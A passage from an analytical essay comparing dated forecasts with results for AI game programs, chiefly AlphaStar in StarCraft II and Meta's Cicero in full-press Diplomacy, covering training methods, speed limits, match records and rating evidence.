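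Financial News' *Faker, Let's Compete* (2025) gave the first quarter of 2026 as the expected release date for xAI's Grok 5. In April 2026 the match still had no date, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker*, and there appear to be no reports of it being played by early December. Musk's wording was "Let's see if Grok 5 can beat" the best team, which is more a challenge than a forecast. Faker did make a forecast, but it can't be tested without a match, so neither side will have been proved wrong if the year ends without one.

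## StarCraft II: AlphaStar and the forecast as it was worded

In January 2019, DeepMind announced that a version of AlphaStar that played only one match-up on one map had beaten two professionals 10–0. In October, it published results for a version that played the whole game under tighter limits and ranked above 99.8% of active players on the European ladder, the online system that matches players of similar skill. Whether a StarCraft forecast looks right can depend on which version it is judged by. Neither version played from video of the screen, which the survey question required.

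### When people expected a professional to lose

In January 2017, Miles Brundage, a researcher interested in how predictable AI progress is, gave a 50% chance that an AI system would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018. He thought existing lines of research and more hardware might be enough, but that the problem might need bigger breakthroughs that would take longer. He set no conditions on the AI's speed, its view of the game or the map.

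He also gave a 60% chance that one of the top three programs in the 2017 StarCraft competition for bots would use deep learning. Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, scored that forecast as narrowly false, because the fourth-placed program used deep learning. His Brier score over 12 forecasts was 0.22, slightly better than chance, and he had overestimated progress in every forecast he got wrong. The forecast about a professional was still open, and he had turned it into a bet.

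By then the forecast looked optimistic. In 2017, the professional player Song Byung-gu had won 4–0 at Sejong University in Seoul against programs from Facebook's AI lab, Australia, Norway and Korea. Slashdot's *Humans Are Still Better Than AI at StarCraft* relayed a description of the match as the first between AI systems and professionals. Nobody involved appears to have made a dated forecast after the match. According to Vinyals and colleagues, no StarCraft program before AlphaStar had beaten even strong amateurs, although the best ones could see the whole map at once or issue tens of thousands of actions a minute.

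DeepMind's own researchers were cautious too. Korzekwa records that Oriol Vinyals, who co-led the project, did not know in March 2018 whether the program would be able to beat the best players. On 3 November, 39 days before AlphaStar first beat a professional, someone asked whether people could play against it that day, and Vinyals answered that it was "still a bit early in the research".

That win, on 12 December 2018, came 19 days before Brundage's deadline, although DeepMind kept it secret until 24 January 2019. His date was almost exactly right. He gets no credit for the probability, because a 50% forecast scores the same whether or not the event happens.

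Forecasters on Metaculus were somewhat less accurate. The question *When will an AI system score an impressive defeat*, which was about beating a professional at StarCraft II, drew 258 forecasters. Their final median was 8 August 2019, and the middle half of their probability fell between 29 January 2019 and 29 July 2020. Metaculus dated the event to the day of DeepMind's announcement, so the median was six and a half months too late. The forecasters had given slightly less than a 25% chance of it happening that early.

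Other people gave their expectations after they already knew the result. In early 2019 Korzekwa asked friends and colleagues whether AlphaStar had arrived when they expected. Of the 16 who had held any expectation, eight said it came at about the right time, seven had expected it later and one had expected it earlier. Jon Dodge, an AI researcher at Oregon State University, told Scientific American that he would have expected to wait another couple of years. People tend to remember their past views as closer to the truth than they were, so they may have been more surprised than they reported.

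### Learning from human games

AlphaStar receives a list of up to 512 units and buildings, with properties such as health and position, and a coarse map of the terrain. Its neural network keeps a memory of the game so far and builds each action in parts. It chooses what to do, then which units should do it, where, and how long to wait before looking at the game again.

DeepMind first trained the network to imitate people by predicting each action that players in the top 22% took in 971,000 recorded games. It then trained the network further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200, close to professional level. With this imitation training alone, the network was better than 84% of players on the ladder.

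Human games mattered because trial and error tends to miss whole branches of strategy in StarCraft. A program that has learned to fight well with ground units will probably lose if it builds aircraft in the next game, because it has not yet learned to use them. Using them well takes thousands of correct steps in a row, which random experiments will almost never produce, so the program learns to avoid aircraft altogether.

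DeepMind therefore kept using the human games after the imitation stage. The program still learned mainly from winning and losing, but training penalized it whenever its choices drifted far from the imitator's. In some games, training also rewarded it for following the opening of a human game, defined by the first 20 units and buildings. Vinyals and colleagues tested how much the human data helped in a smaller experiment with one map and one race. The program reached an internal rating of 1,540 with every use of human data but only 149 without any, below the 418 of the easiest opponent built into the game.

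### The league

The program then improved through self-play. DeepMind's October announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), explains that strategies in StarCraft tend to cycle under simple self-play because each type of army beats some others and loses to the rest.

AlphaStar practised more often against the past opponents it was less likely to beat. Another known remedy is to practise against all past versions equally often, but that wastes most games on opponents the program already beats. If AlphaStar beat an opponent with probability *x*, that opponent's weight in the draw was (1 − *x*)^*p*, where a larger *p* puts more emphasis on the hardest opponents. For example, if *p* is 2 and the program beats three past opponents 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81. The program then plays the hardest opponent in 76% of these games, the middle one in 23% and the easiest in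 1%.

Even this method can only correct weaknesses that some earlier version happens to punish. DeepMind's solution was to train other programs to look for them. The league for the October version had 12 learning programs, or agents:

- Three main agents, one for each of the game's races (Protoss, Terran and Zerg), tried to beat everyone. They played 35% of their games against the current main agents and 50% against past players chosen by the formula above. The remaining 15% were against old versions they had forgotten how to beat and exploiters from earlier in training.
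- Three main exploiters tried only to beat the main agents. When an exploiter won more than 70% of its games against all three, or ran out of time, DeepMind saved a copy in the league. It then reset the exploiter to the imitation stage so that it would look for a new weakness.
- Six league exploiters searched for strategies that no player in the league could beat.

An exploiter is like a training partner who practises one awkward attack until the main player learns to stop it, so it does not have to be a good all-round player.

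Each agent trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's machine-learning chips, and the league accumulated almost 900 saved players. In the smaller experiment, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824. Vinyals and colleagues also searched the full league for three-way cycles in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. They found about three million that included an exploiter but only about 200 among main agents alone, so the main agents had largely avoided such cycles. All these games were between programs, however, and a human may still find an attack that the exploiters missed.

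### Ten wins and one loss

AlphaStar beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 on 12 December 2018 and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 a week later. TLO played Zerg professionally but agreed to play Protoss, with which he was also a Grandmaster (the top league, with 200 players in each region). MaNa played his usual race and was a strong professional, but not the best in the world. He seems to have finished 13th in the 2018 World Championship Series Circuit, according to *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020).

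This version could play only Protoss against Protoss on one map, Catalyst. It could also see every visible unit on the map at once, without moving a camera. Human players see one screenful at a time, plus a small overview map, and spend much of the game deciding where to look.

MaNa faced a different opponent in each game of his 5–0 loss, a condition that received less attention than the camera. According to the January announcement, DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the final system was a mixture of agents from the league, and DeepMind drew a different one for each game. A professional who loses the first game of a series normally uses what it revealed in the second, but MaNa's next opponent could play quite differently.

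On 24 January MaNa won a live game against a new agent that had to move a camera. He found a form of harassment that made the agent repeatedly mismanage its units. Korzekwa considers three explanations. The camera may have been too much of a complication, the agent may have needed more than its seven days of training, or all the agents may have had flaws that MaNa needed six games to find. He favours the first two. The agent had trained only as long as the agents that played TLO, which had lost 94% of their league games against the agents that later beat MaNa. One game isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but what players later found on the ladder makes the third more plausible.

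DeepMind argued that the camera hardly mattered, because the new agent had exceeded a rating of 7,000 on the company's internal leaderboard, almost level with an agent that saw the whole map. Those internal ratings probably overstated how well the agents would do against humans. The October version trained for much longer but rated only about 6,050 on average against people, though it also had tighter speed limits and had to learn all three races.

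### Averages and bursts

DeepMind also argued that AlphaStar had not won through speed. It averaged 277 actions per minute in its ten wins, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. Its average delay between seeing something and acting on it was 350 milliseconds. Many viewers objected that these averages hid the moments that decided the games. Five days later, DeepMind clarified that TLO's figure was high because he used rapid-fire keys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

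Korzekwa examined the recordings to see what each side was doing at its fastest. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 APM to his 270, and its fastest five seconds reached 495 APM to his 615. But MaNa hit his peak early in the game, when he was switching between his workers and his main building without giving either a new order. AlphaStar hit its peak in the battle that probably decided the game, when it was moving units separately, picking off the weakest enemies and lifting others off the ground with a special ability.

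He then measured the peaks of professionals in 15 tournament recordings.

| | Five-second peaks |
|---|---|
| Professionals outside combat | often 550–600 APM |
| Professionals in combat | mostly 200–350 APM |
| Highest human combat speed without padding or base-building | probably 400–450 APM |
| Lowest combat peak found for a winning professional | 215 APM |
| AlphaStar's lowest combat peak in a win over MaNa | just under 500 APM |

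Korzekwa found six occasions when AlphaStar averaged more than 500 actions per minute in combat for over five seconds, with perfect accuracy and no wasted commands. He concluded that speed substantially influenced the match and was probably the main reason AlphaStar won.

Korzekwa's measurements may be inaccurate because he is not an expert player and had to judge by eye whether each burst was mostly combat. His software could also misplace events by a few seconds, which is a serious problem when the interval is only five seconds. But he looked for exceptionally fast professionals, so the gap between AlphaStar and ordinary professionals was probably larger than he measured.

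Human players can also reach a high APM in bursts more easily than it seems. Serral, one of the best players in the world, once reached 600 APM for ten seconds, but about a third of those actions came from holding down a key to repeat one order. As a test, Korzekwa played a match full of pointless commands. His average rose from 50 to 130 APM, and he played about as well as before.

DeepMind had capped AlphaStar's speed in December, but it based the caps on human statistics that included this padding. According to Vinyals, the program could issue up to 600 actions a minute over any five seconds and 300 over any full minute. The first cap allowed 50 actions in five seconds, and the program could use all 50 in the first second. The caps also didn't limit precision. AlphaStar never missed a click, and in one game it controlled units on three fronts at once. Some viewers suggested adding random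 errors that grew with speed, since people click less accurately when they hurry.

For the October version, DeepMind lowered the cap to 22 actions in any five seconds and began to count camera movements as actions. The new cap equals 264 actions a minute, not far below the old one-minute limit of 300, but it is less than half the old five-second limit. Although the two caps may count repeated actions differently, the change was clearly aimed at the bursts of actions that critics had complained about.

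On the ladder, the new version averaged 200 to 259 APM, depending on its race, while human players averaged 234 to 317. Its peaks were also lower than theirs. TLO wrote that the program's control was excellent but not beyond what a human could theoretically achieve. He was not a neutral judge, since he had advised DeepMind on the limits and co-authored the October paper. Korzekwa independently reached a similar view from recordings that players had posted, in which the program peaked at about 380 APM, outside combat.

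No speed limit could settle the dispute completely. Some StarCraft players wanted to see a program win at a speed clearly below a human's, so that only its decisions could explain the result. Others would accept human speed, but then someone has to separate precise combat orders from routine production and nervous clicking, which Korzekwa found hard even with a full record of every command. Speed and strategy can each make up for some weakness in the other, but nobody knows how much.

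### Ninety games on the ladder

DeepMind tested the October version on Battle.net, the game's online service, against players who had opted in to the chance of facing it. AlphaStar used anonymous accounts and was not given its opponents' identities. It now played as and against all three races, on four maps.

The camera made AlphaStar's view closer to a human's, but the program still received lists of units instead of an image. For visible enemies outside its camera, it received only the owner, the type and the position. It could select its own units anywhere on the map more flexibly than people can. Compared with people, it aimed more accurately outside the camera view and less accurately inside it. In a test with imitation-only agents, the camera restriction lowered the win rate against the game's "Elite" built-in opponent from 96% to 87%.

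After 27 days of training, AlphaStar played a first round of games that put it in the top 0.5% of players. Some players then noticed three accounts that had played the same number of games over a similar period, and DeepMind had to stop the round while the ratings were still rising. DeepMind spread the final version's games over more accounts. AlphaStar played 30 games as each of the three races, and Scientific American reports that it won 61 of the 90.

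TLO's rating was 6,336, higher than any of AlphaStar's three. Battle.net's formula for a player's chance of winning divides their rating lead by 568 and converts the result to a probability using the cumulative normal curve, so a 100-point lead means winning about 57% of games. The last column uses this formula to give AlphaStar's chance of beating TLO at each rating.

| Race | AlphaStar's rating | Games | Implied chance of beating TLO |
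|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 30 | 46% |
| Terran | 6,048 | 30 | 31% |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 30 | 19% |

With thirty games, each rating has a standard error of roughly 130 points, so the Protoss agent may have been at least as good as TLO. But the table makes it unlikely that AlphaStar was already superhuman. The same formula would give the Protoss agent a 10% chance of beating a player rated 7,000.

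These ratings also come from games against people who usually had no reason to think they were facing a program. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test did not measure how well AlphaStar would hold up against an opponent who could play it repeatedly, and there were signs that it would not do well. In recordings of games from the summer, before the final version, Korzekwa saw it trap itself inside its own base with new buildings, crowd its army into dangerous narrow passages and persist with failing plans. MaNa, in a comment that DeepMind published with the October results, said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

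Dave Churchill, an AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, told Scientific American that AlphaStar was the strongest StarCraft program so far but "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level". DeepMind considered its StarCraft challenge complete.

### Five games against Serral

Within days of Churchill's comment, AlphaStar played Serral, the 2018 world champion, at BlizzCon, the game publisher's annual convention. It won four games out of five. It played three of the games as Protoss, its best race, and lost the one it played as Terran. According to one viewer's analysis, it kept building units suited to stopping an early Zerg attack even after Serral had moved on to stronger ones, and two of its wins were very close.

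Serral had no warm-up and was not using his own equipment, a serious handicap in a game that depends on hundreds of practised movements a minute. A streamer who faced AlphaStar at the same event under similar conditions won seven games out of ten, and by the end had reportedly worked out how the program tended to play. Accounts of the Serral games also differ. Levermore later cited a score of two wins in three, with heavy restrictions on Serral.

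If the score was 4–1, an evenly matched program would do at least that well 19% of the time, and a true win rate as low as 34% is plausible by the one-in-twenty standard. The games show that Churchill's verdict was too harsh, since a program far below championship level would rarely win four times, even against a champion who had not warmed up. Whether AlphaStar would have won a series Serral had prepared for remains uncertain.

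### The survey question, clause by clause

The researchers surveyed in 2016 were asked when it would be feasible for a program, given a video of the screen, to beat the best human StarCraft II players at least half the time. By the simplest calculation, their median answer was mid-2021.

"The best human players" could mean leading professionals in general or only the few at the very top. Serral was one of those few, while MaNa was a leading professional but not at the very top. The plural and the superlative both suggest the narrower meaning, and the broader one would make the clause almost the same as Brundage's forecast about any professional.

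AlphaStar won at least half its games against all three named opponents. Against TLO and MaNa, it had bursts of speed and a view of the whole map, and TLO was playing his second race. Against Serral, it played under much fairer limits, but they played only five games and Serral's conditions were poor. The ladder ratings, however, suggest that it would win less than half its games against any leading professional. AlphaStar may well have met this clause by November 2019, but nobody has tested it properly.

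AlphaStar did not meet the forecast's last clause, which required the program to play from the picture alone, because both versions read the game as data. Developers could presumably still use any data in training.

Levermore initially counted the milestone as met when he reviewed the survey in March 2023. Alexander objected that AlphaStar had beaten 99.8% of players but not the champions, and said he knew of no progress since. Levermore agreed that "the best" should mean the very best and changed his answer within days. His published table marks the milestone as false. He cited the strength of the opponents, although the video requirement alone would have ruled it out.

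Another reader replied that either answer was reasonable, because the question was about what was feasible and set no limit on speed. By this argument, a lab could have removed AlphaStar's speed limits, which should be enough to beat anyone, and added a second network to turn the screen image into the list of units AlphaStar needs.

Removing the limits on AlphaStar's speed would probably help it against human players, though this is less obvious than it sounds. When Vinyals and colleagues raised the limit in a small experiment, the program became weaker. They suspected that it had spent its training perfecting its control of individual units instead of learning a wider range of strategies. But the training was short, and the opponents were programs that could also act very quickly, whereas a human could not match thousands of precise actions a minute.

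Reading the screen would have taken more work than the reply implied. The game can produce an image and a matching list of units for any moment, so training data would have been plentiful. But AlphaStar's list also includes facts that people have to remember or infer, such as how soon an enemy unit can fire again, whether it has better armour and what is standing behind a larger unit. The program would therefore have needed retraining with less information. Producing images for millions of games would also have taken a lot of computing power, which is why OpenAI avoided it for Dota 2.

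These look like problems that DeepMind could have solved in a year with the resources it had already spent on AlphaStar. Machine-learning specialists also told Korzekwa in 2019 that they thought playing from the screen was within reach. The strict version of the task was therefore probably feasible by mid-2021, which would make the survey's median about right or slightly too late. This is still a judgement, because no lab appears to have tried the task at full scale. No program reported by December 2026 seems to have met the strict wording, and by then the panel's 90% date, mid-2026, had also passed. If the task is much harder than it looks, the forecast was too early.

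On a lenient reading that ignores the video requirement, the median was about two and a half years late if the wins over MaNa count, or a little over a year and a half late if only the Serral games do. The respondents who named dates put a 10% chance on success by mid-2018, which implies a chance not much above 10% by December 2018, compared with Brundage's 50%.

Korzekwa's informal survey in early 2019 avoids the problem of feasibility because it asked when the public would see a program that used only the screen image, acted at human speed and was clearly better than the best players. The median answer was two years, or early 2021, which was too early by more than five years, although the respondents could not have known that DeepMind was about to stop.

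## Diplomacy: Cicero, 2022

In the autumn of 2022, Meta's Cicero played 40 online games of full-press Diplomacy, the version with private negotiation, and scored nearly twice as many points as an equal split among the players would have given it. The few people who had predicted a date for expert-level play had expected it later. No program appears to have demonstrated superhuman play in full-press Diplomacy.

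### Expert play or superhuman play

Noam Brown, who had helped build Libratus and Pluribus, began working on Diplomacy in 2019 and thought then that success would take a decade. That would mean about 2029, some seven years after Cicero. He recalled this estimate in USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* (2022), a reprint of a *Science* news story, but only after the program had worked, and he did not define success.

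Yoram Bachrach of DeepMind, who had worked on the version without messages, was also cautious and gave no date. *Human-level Full-Press Diplomacy (some bare facts)* quotes his February 2021 comment that "these are early days" for games mixing cooperation and competition.

The best recorded forecast came from Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, August 2021) narrates the next five years of AI, year by year. In the entry for 2025, AI systems can play Diplomacy "as well as human experts". He first subtitled the essay "Daniel's median future", so we can reasonably treat 2025 as his median, but he gave no probabilities and warned that he had made up many details.

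Cicero finished its games in October 2022, so the predicted date of 2025 was two to three years too late. Kokotajlo later commented that the Diplomacy result had come sooner than he expected. Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, also lists the Diplomacy prediction among the scenario's misses.

Kokotajlo was right about the general design, in which a language model is one part of a larger system. But he seems to have overestimated how large a model the task needed. He imagined models with trillions of parameters, while Cicero's language model had 2.7 billion. He also imagined a new website where the program would train against huge numbers of people, but Cicero's language model learned from records of old games.

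Forecasters on Metaculus answered a harder question, *When will AI first be revealed to be superhuman* (2022), which opened in July 2022, four months before Meta announced Cicero. In December 2024 the median forecast was 20 November 2025, and by August 2025 it had moved to 26 November 2026. Forecasters were still predicting future dates two years after Cicero, so they evidently did not count it as superhuman. Both median dates have now passed, and nobody seems to have announced a program that would settle the question.

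### Why self-play is not enough

Self-play had been enough for poker and Dota 2, but a Diplomacy program also has to cooperate with people. Copies of a program playing each other can develop conventions for proposing an alliance or keeping a truce that humans may not understand. Language is the clearest example, since nothing leads programs to use English if they learn to communicate only with each other.

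Self-play has the same problem in no-press Diplomacy, where players cannot send messages. Meta's earlier program DORA learned this version entirely from self-play. It was superhuman in a two-player variant, where it needed no allies, and did very well in the seven-player game against copies of itself, but it played poorly with six human-like players. According to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, starting from an imitation of human play helps, but self-play still drifts away from human conventions. More computing power would not solve this, because a program can become excellent at cooperating in a way that no human uses.

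### Giving a language model a plan

Meta obtained records of 125,261 games from the website webDiplomacy, 40,408 of which included messages. The researchers took a language model pretrained on internet text and trained it further on nearly 13 million of these messages. It learned to predict what a player would write next, given the board, the conversations so far and the player's rating.

A model trained only in this way would imitate average negotiators and often propose useless moves, so Bakhtin and colleagues also gave it an *intent*, a set of planned orders for each message's sender and recipient. If the plan is for Cicero to move into Bulgaria with the recipient's support, the model writes a message asking for that support.

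To train the model, the researchers had to label every old message with an intent. Players lie and change their minds, so the orders that followed a message did not reliably show its intent. The researchers therefore trained a second model to predict orders from conversations, using only turns in which the players seemed to have been honest. For each message, this model predicted what the two players would do if they stopped talking at that point and agreed. In a small test, its labels matched the message 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

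During a game, Cicero repeats these steps:

1. The planner predicts everyone's moves and chooses orders for Cicero.
2. For each conversation, it considers the orders the other player might plausibly accept and picks those that help Cicero most.
3. The language model writes possible messages that fit both sets of orders.
4. Filters reject bad messages, and Cicero sends one that passes.
5. The planner recalculates whenever Cicero sends or receives a message, and the latest plan becomes Cicero's orders at the end of the turn.

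Cicero was mostly honest because its messages were based on the orders it intended to play. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on the project, explains in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that this was a strategic choice. The drawback was that an honest program can tell an enemy where it is about to attack.

### Predicting people with piKL

The planner could not rely on imitation alone to predict the other players. In one test position, a model trained to imitate humans gave a 94% chance that England would move an army to Norway. After Russia thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium instead, which England had not agreed to do, the model gave an 85% chance of the move to Belgium. In human games, such thanks usually follow a real agreement, so the model had learned to treat them as a sign of one. An opponent could have exploited this weakness by pretending that Cicero had made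 a promise.

Cicero instead used a method called piKL, which assumes that people want to score well but also tend to play in familiar ways. Each player is treated as maximising

*expected score − λ × D(π, τ)*

Here π is the player's strategy, τ is the strategy that the imitation model predicts from the board and the conversation, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. A larger λ keeps π closer to τ. The best strategy gives each action a probability proportional to τ × exp(*Q*/λ), where *Q* is the action's expected score.

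Suppose the imitation model gives a player an 80% chance of retreating and a 20% chance of attacking, but attacking would raise the player's expected score by five percentage points. The prediction depends on λ as follows.

| λ | Chance of retreat | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 22% |
| 0.05 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.01 | 3% | 97% |

The value of an attack also depends on what the other players do. piKL therefore starts with a guess at each player's strategy, recalculates each one many times in response to the others, and averages the results.

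Cicero used a much smaller λ, 0.003, to choose its own orders than to predict other players' orders. At this setting, if the imitation model gave one order 100 times the probability of another, Cicero would still choose the less likely order when its expected score was more than about 1.4 percentage points higher. Cicero could therefore predict human-like play from others without copying human mistakes.

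The planner in effect judged promises by whether keeping them would be in the other player's interest, and had no separate component for detecting lies. In one example, Cicero, playing France, offered to end a fight with England. When England agreed, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that England would retreat, and withdrew its own fleet. When England refused, Cicero predicted a 90% chance that England would attack, and kept fighting. When England demanded that Cicero also abandon two important positions, Cicero moved its fleet away but kept its armies in place.

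Private conversations made prediction harder, because an enemy does not know what Cicero has agreed with an ally. The planner therefore predicted each player's moves from the board and that player's own conversation with Cicero.

Meta still used self-play to learn the value of each position. Copies of the planner played each other, and piKL kept their moves close to those humans would make. In simulated games against six programs that imitated humans, Cicero scored 32.0% with these values and 25.8% with values learned only from human games.

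### Diplodocus and the game without messages

Meta tested a closely related method in Diplodocus, a program for no-press Diplomacy. Diplodocus drew λ at random from a range of values when predicting people's moves, to account for some players being more predictable than others. It then chose its own moves with a low λ, as Cicero did.

The tournament had 200 games and 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, and everyone was anonymous. Two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores among the 48 participants with more than two games. They ranked first and third on Elo, a rating that accounts for opponents' strength.

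These results are closer to superhuman play than Cicero's, though the tournament was not a long match against the world's best specialists. Zijlstra says that Diplodocus "really pushed the skill ceiling" of the no-press game. For example, it played Germany mainly as a naval power, although people traditionally rely on its armies. But Kokotajlo's forecast was about a program that could talk with other players, so Diplodocus alone would not satisfy it.

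### Removing bad messages

The language model made mistakes even with a plan to follow. Experts examined its unfiltered messages in 126 situations and found that 87% were consistent with the state of the game and 93% with the plan. With neither the game state nor the plan as input, the figures were 62% and 76%.

Bakhtin and colleagues used several filters to catch the remaining errors:

- Sixteen classifiers looked for nonsense. The team had trained them to tell real messages from versions with deliberate mistakes, such as a changed place name. Together they caught 83% of the nonsense in a test set, but in live games they rejected about half of everything the model wrote.
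- Another filter looked for messages that contradicted the plan, and caught about 65% of them.
- A third estimated how the recipient would react and rejected messages that would hurt Cicero, for instance by revealing an attack. Experts preferred the messages it accepted 62% of the time, so it was only modestly better than chance.

Some mistakes still got past the filters. In one test game, Cicero asked Italy to move to Venice and then objected to the move. Jonathan Gratch, who studies negotiation at the University of Southern California, told *Science* that the rate of inconsistent messages, about 10%, suggested Cicero was "saying a lot of crap". That rate comes from ratings of messages before filtering, so people playing against Cicero probably saw fewer errors.

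### Forty games

Cicero played against 82 different people in an online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, whereas an equal split among the seven players in a game would give each 14.3%. Bakhtin and colleagues also report that the other players averaged 12.4%, less than half of Cicero's score. That average follows from Cicero's own score, because its six opponents in each game shared the remaining 74.2%, so it is not separate evidence of Cicero's strength.

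A score of 25.8% is good but far from total victory. A player with eight supply centres would get about 24% if the other survivors had ten, eight, five and three.

Cicero's rank depends on which players are included.

| Players included | Cicero's rank by average score |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 10th of 83 |
| More than one game | 4th of 46 |
| At least five games | 2nd of 19 |

The widely reported claim that Cicero finished in the top 10% comes from the second row. Ranking everyone together is less useful, because six of the nine people above Cicero had played only once. But one person averaged 35.1% over 11 games, well above Cicero's average. Eleven games are too few to show whether this player was better than Cicero, but the result is a good reason not to call Cicero superhuman.

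Cicero also won a 21-participant tournament within the league. Participants could play up to six games, and only their best three counted. This favored those who played more games, and only six participants had played five or more.

Bakhtin and colleagues claimed that Cicero played at a human level and did not call it superhuman. The summary printed with their article in *Science* had a stronger headline, "AI masters Diplomacy", but its text described a program that played well above the human average.

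### What the league did not test

Each negotiation period lasted five minutes, so a player talking to all six rivals had less than a minute for each. Cicero could hold these conversations at the same time. Meta gave each conversation its own machine with eight graphics processors and used another machine to update Cicero's orders. The researchers suspect that time pressure also helped hide Cicero's errors, and they expect slower games, with more detailed negotiations, to be harder.

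Games ended after the in-game year 1908, the eighth year of play, even if nobody had won. The scoring system then divided the points among the survivors, so a program could do well by building and keeping a strong position without winning outright. Longer games would probably have tested Cicero more, because it planned its messages around the current turn and did not model how they might affect a relationship later.

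The opponents varied in skill. Thirty-seven of the 82 played only one game, and 14 finished with an average score of zero. The 18 other people who played at least five games are a better comparison group, but they were playing in an online league rather than a world championship.

The players did not know that one of them was a program. The website said it took part in AI research, but Meta did not tell the players about Cicero until the study was over. After one game, a player said in a chat that they suspected a bot, but no message during a game showed that anyone else had noticed.

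Kokotajlo has a serious reservation about Cicero. In an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he said that it was "kind of cheating" because it matched humans only when they did not know it was a program. He recalled that Meta feared people who knew would talk it into giving up its resources. Bakhtin and colleagues give a different reason for not telling players. They say people might cooperate either more or less with a known program than with a human. In Meta's earlier no-press games, some players had tried to identify the program in order to attack it.

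### When people knew about the program

Meta AI (2022) released Cicero's code, which let other researchers test it with people who knew that programs were playing. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran 24 games with ten-minute turns for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024). They recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 a game. Each game had two to four humans, and copies of Cicero filled the other places.

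Copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 places across the 24 games, and one of them won in 20 games. If every place had had the same chance of winning, Cicero would have won about 14 games on average, and 20 or more about 1% of the time. The result is therefore good evidence that Cicero was stronger than these human players. The humans also played France, the strongest country in the researchers' tests, more often than any other country.

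Cicero's advantage over the humans depended on the country played. Cicero finished its games as Austria with an average of 7.9 supply centres, while humans playing Austria averaged 1.0. For Italy, the averages were 4.1 and 3.9.

Kokotajlo's claim that Cicero needed secrecy therefore looks too strong. The experiment does not quite refute it, because most of the opponents were other copies of Cicero, which had no reason to single out a program. Six humans who knew the seventh player was a program could join forces against it, and nobody appears to have published a test of whether they would.

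Wongkamjan and colleagues also measured persuasion. Before each negotiation, the human players entered the orders they planned to give, and the researchers recorded Cicero's plans from its software. They counted an attempt as successful if the recipient's final orders included a suggested move that was not in the original plan.

| Who suggested the move | Success with humans | Success with Cicero |
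|---|---|---|
| Humans | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

Humans were about twice as good as Cicero at persuading other humans. Distrust may explain part of the difference, since the players knew that programs were present. They thought that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of those from humans. But Cicero broke its commitments less often than the humans did, although only about half of the broken commitments that the detection software flagged were real.

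People also marked more of their messages to Cicero as deliberate lies (about 5%) than of their messages to each other (2%), which suggests that they often recognised it. The researchers' direct measure of recognition is less convincing. By the end of a game, players' guesses about which opponents were programs had an average F-score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect. But about two thirds of each person's opponents were programs, so by the usual formula someone who guessed "program" every time would have scored about 0.79.

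### How much the talking mattered

Gratch doubted that Cicero's conversations contributed much to its success, and later experiments partly support this view. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games between copies of Cicero. Some copies could send normal messages, some could send only messages about moves, and some sent random messages from old games. The best form of communication added 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages, a difference not distinguishable from zero, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

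In Meta's own earlier simulations against six programs that imitated humans, Cicero's score fell from 32.0% to 13.7% if it sent no messages, but what it wrote hardly mattered. Removing the nonsense filters raised its score to 35.8%, because more messages got through, and settings that made it more talkative raised it to 50.4%. The programs had learned that friendly players send many messages, so they cooperated with anyone who wrote a lot. Bakhtin and colleagues warn that such opponents are a poor test of dialogue.

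The league games are more informative because the other players were human. The researchers compared the orders Cicero gave with those it would have given before each round of negotiation. Negotiating raised the number of coordinated moves from 2.1 to 2.6 per game, where a coordinated move is one that a player made with another player's support. Human players averaged 3.5. Cicero coordinated less than the people it was beating, so most of its advantage probably came from choosing better moves.

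This matters for Brown's forecast because he had found the idea of a program that negotiates and builds trust especially far-fetched. Cicero negotiated well enough to keep its allies, but it reached expert-level scores without being as persuasive as expert players.

### General language models and the untested top level

Cicero needed a large collection of human games and a planner built for Diplomacy. Later projects tried to reduce this dependence. Richelieu uses self-play, and DipLLM adapts a language model with relatively little extra training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes software that lets any language model play the full-press game, so researchers can compare general models without building a special program for each one.

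In April 2026, traders on the forecasting site Manifold gave a 56% chance that general-purpose AI models would score above the human average over 40 games on webDiplomacy by 2028 (*Will general purpose AI models beat average score of human players*). Cicero far exceeded this standard in 2022, but only with specialised training. The market was still open, which suggests that nobody had run a suitable test, so their estimate is weak evidence of what current models can do.

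In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo predicted that developers would use the technology behind their Diplomacy programs to build useful assistants. He told Collier that this was "totally wrong", because companies trained their assistants on mathematics, coding and web research instead of games.

The strongest human players helped develop and assess Cicero, but they do not seem to have played it in a formal match. Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion, co-authored the Cicero paper and praised the program's patience and ability to build rapport. Wongkamjan and colleagues say that Cicero's victories included games against top players, but they do not name these players or report their results separately. A convincing test of superhuman play would need many full-press games against leading players, with time to negotiate properly and a chance for the players to study the program first. No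 such test appears to have taken place by December 2026.

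## How far off the forecasts were under strict and lenient readings

Eleven dated forecasts about the four games are specific enough to compare with results. On the lenient reading, the forecasts range from about seven years too late to more than five years too early. On the strict reading, only four of the eleven predicted results have clearly happened.

### The forecasts side by side

When a forecaster gave a range, the table uses its midpoint. For the 2016 survey, it uses the simplest median, which comes from the respondents who named dates.

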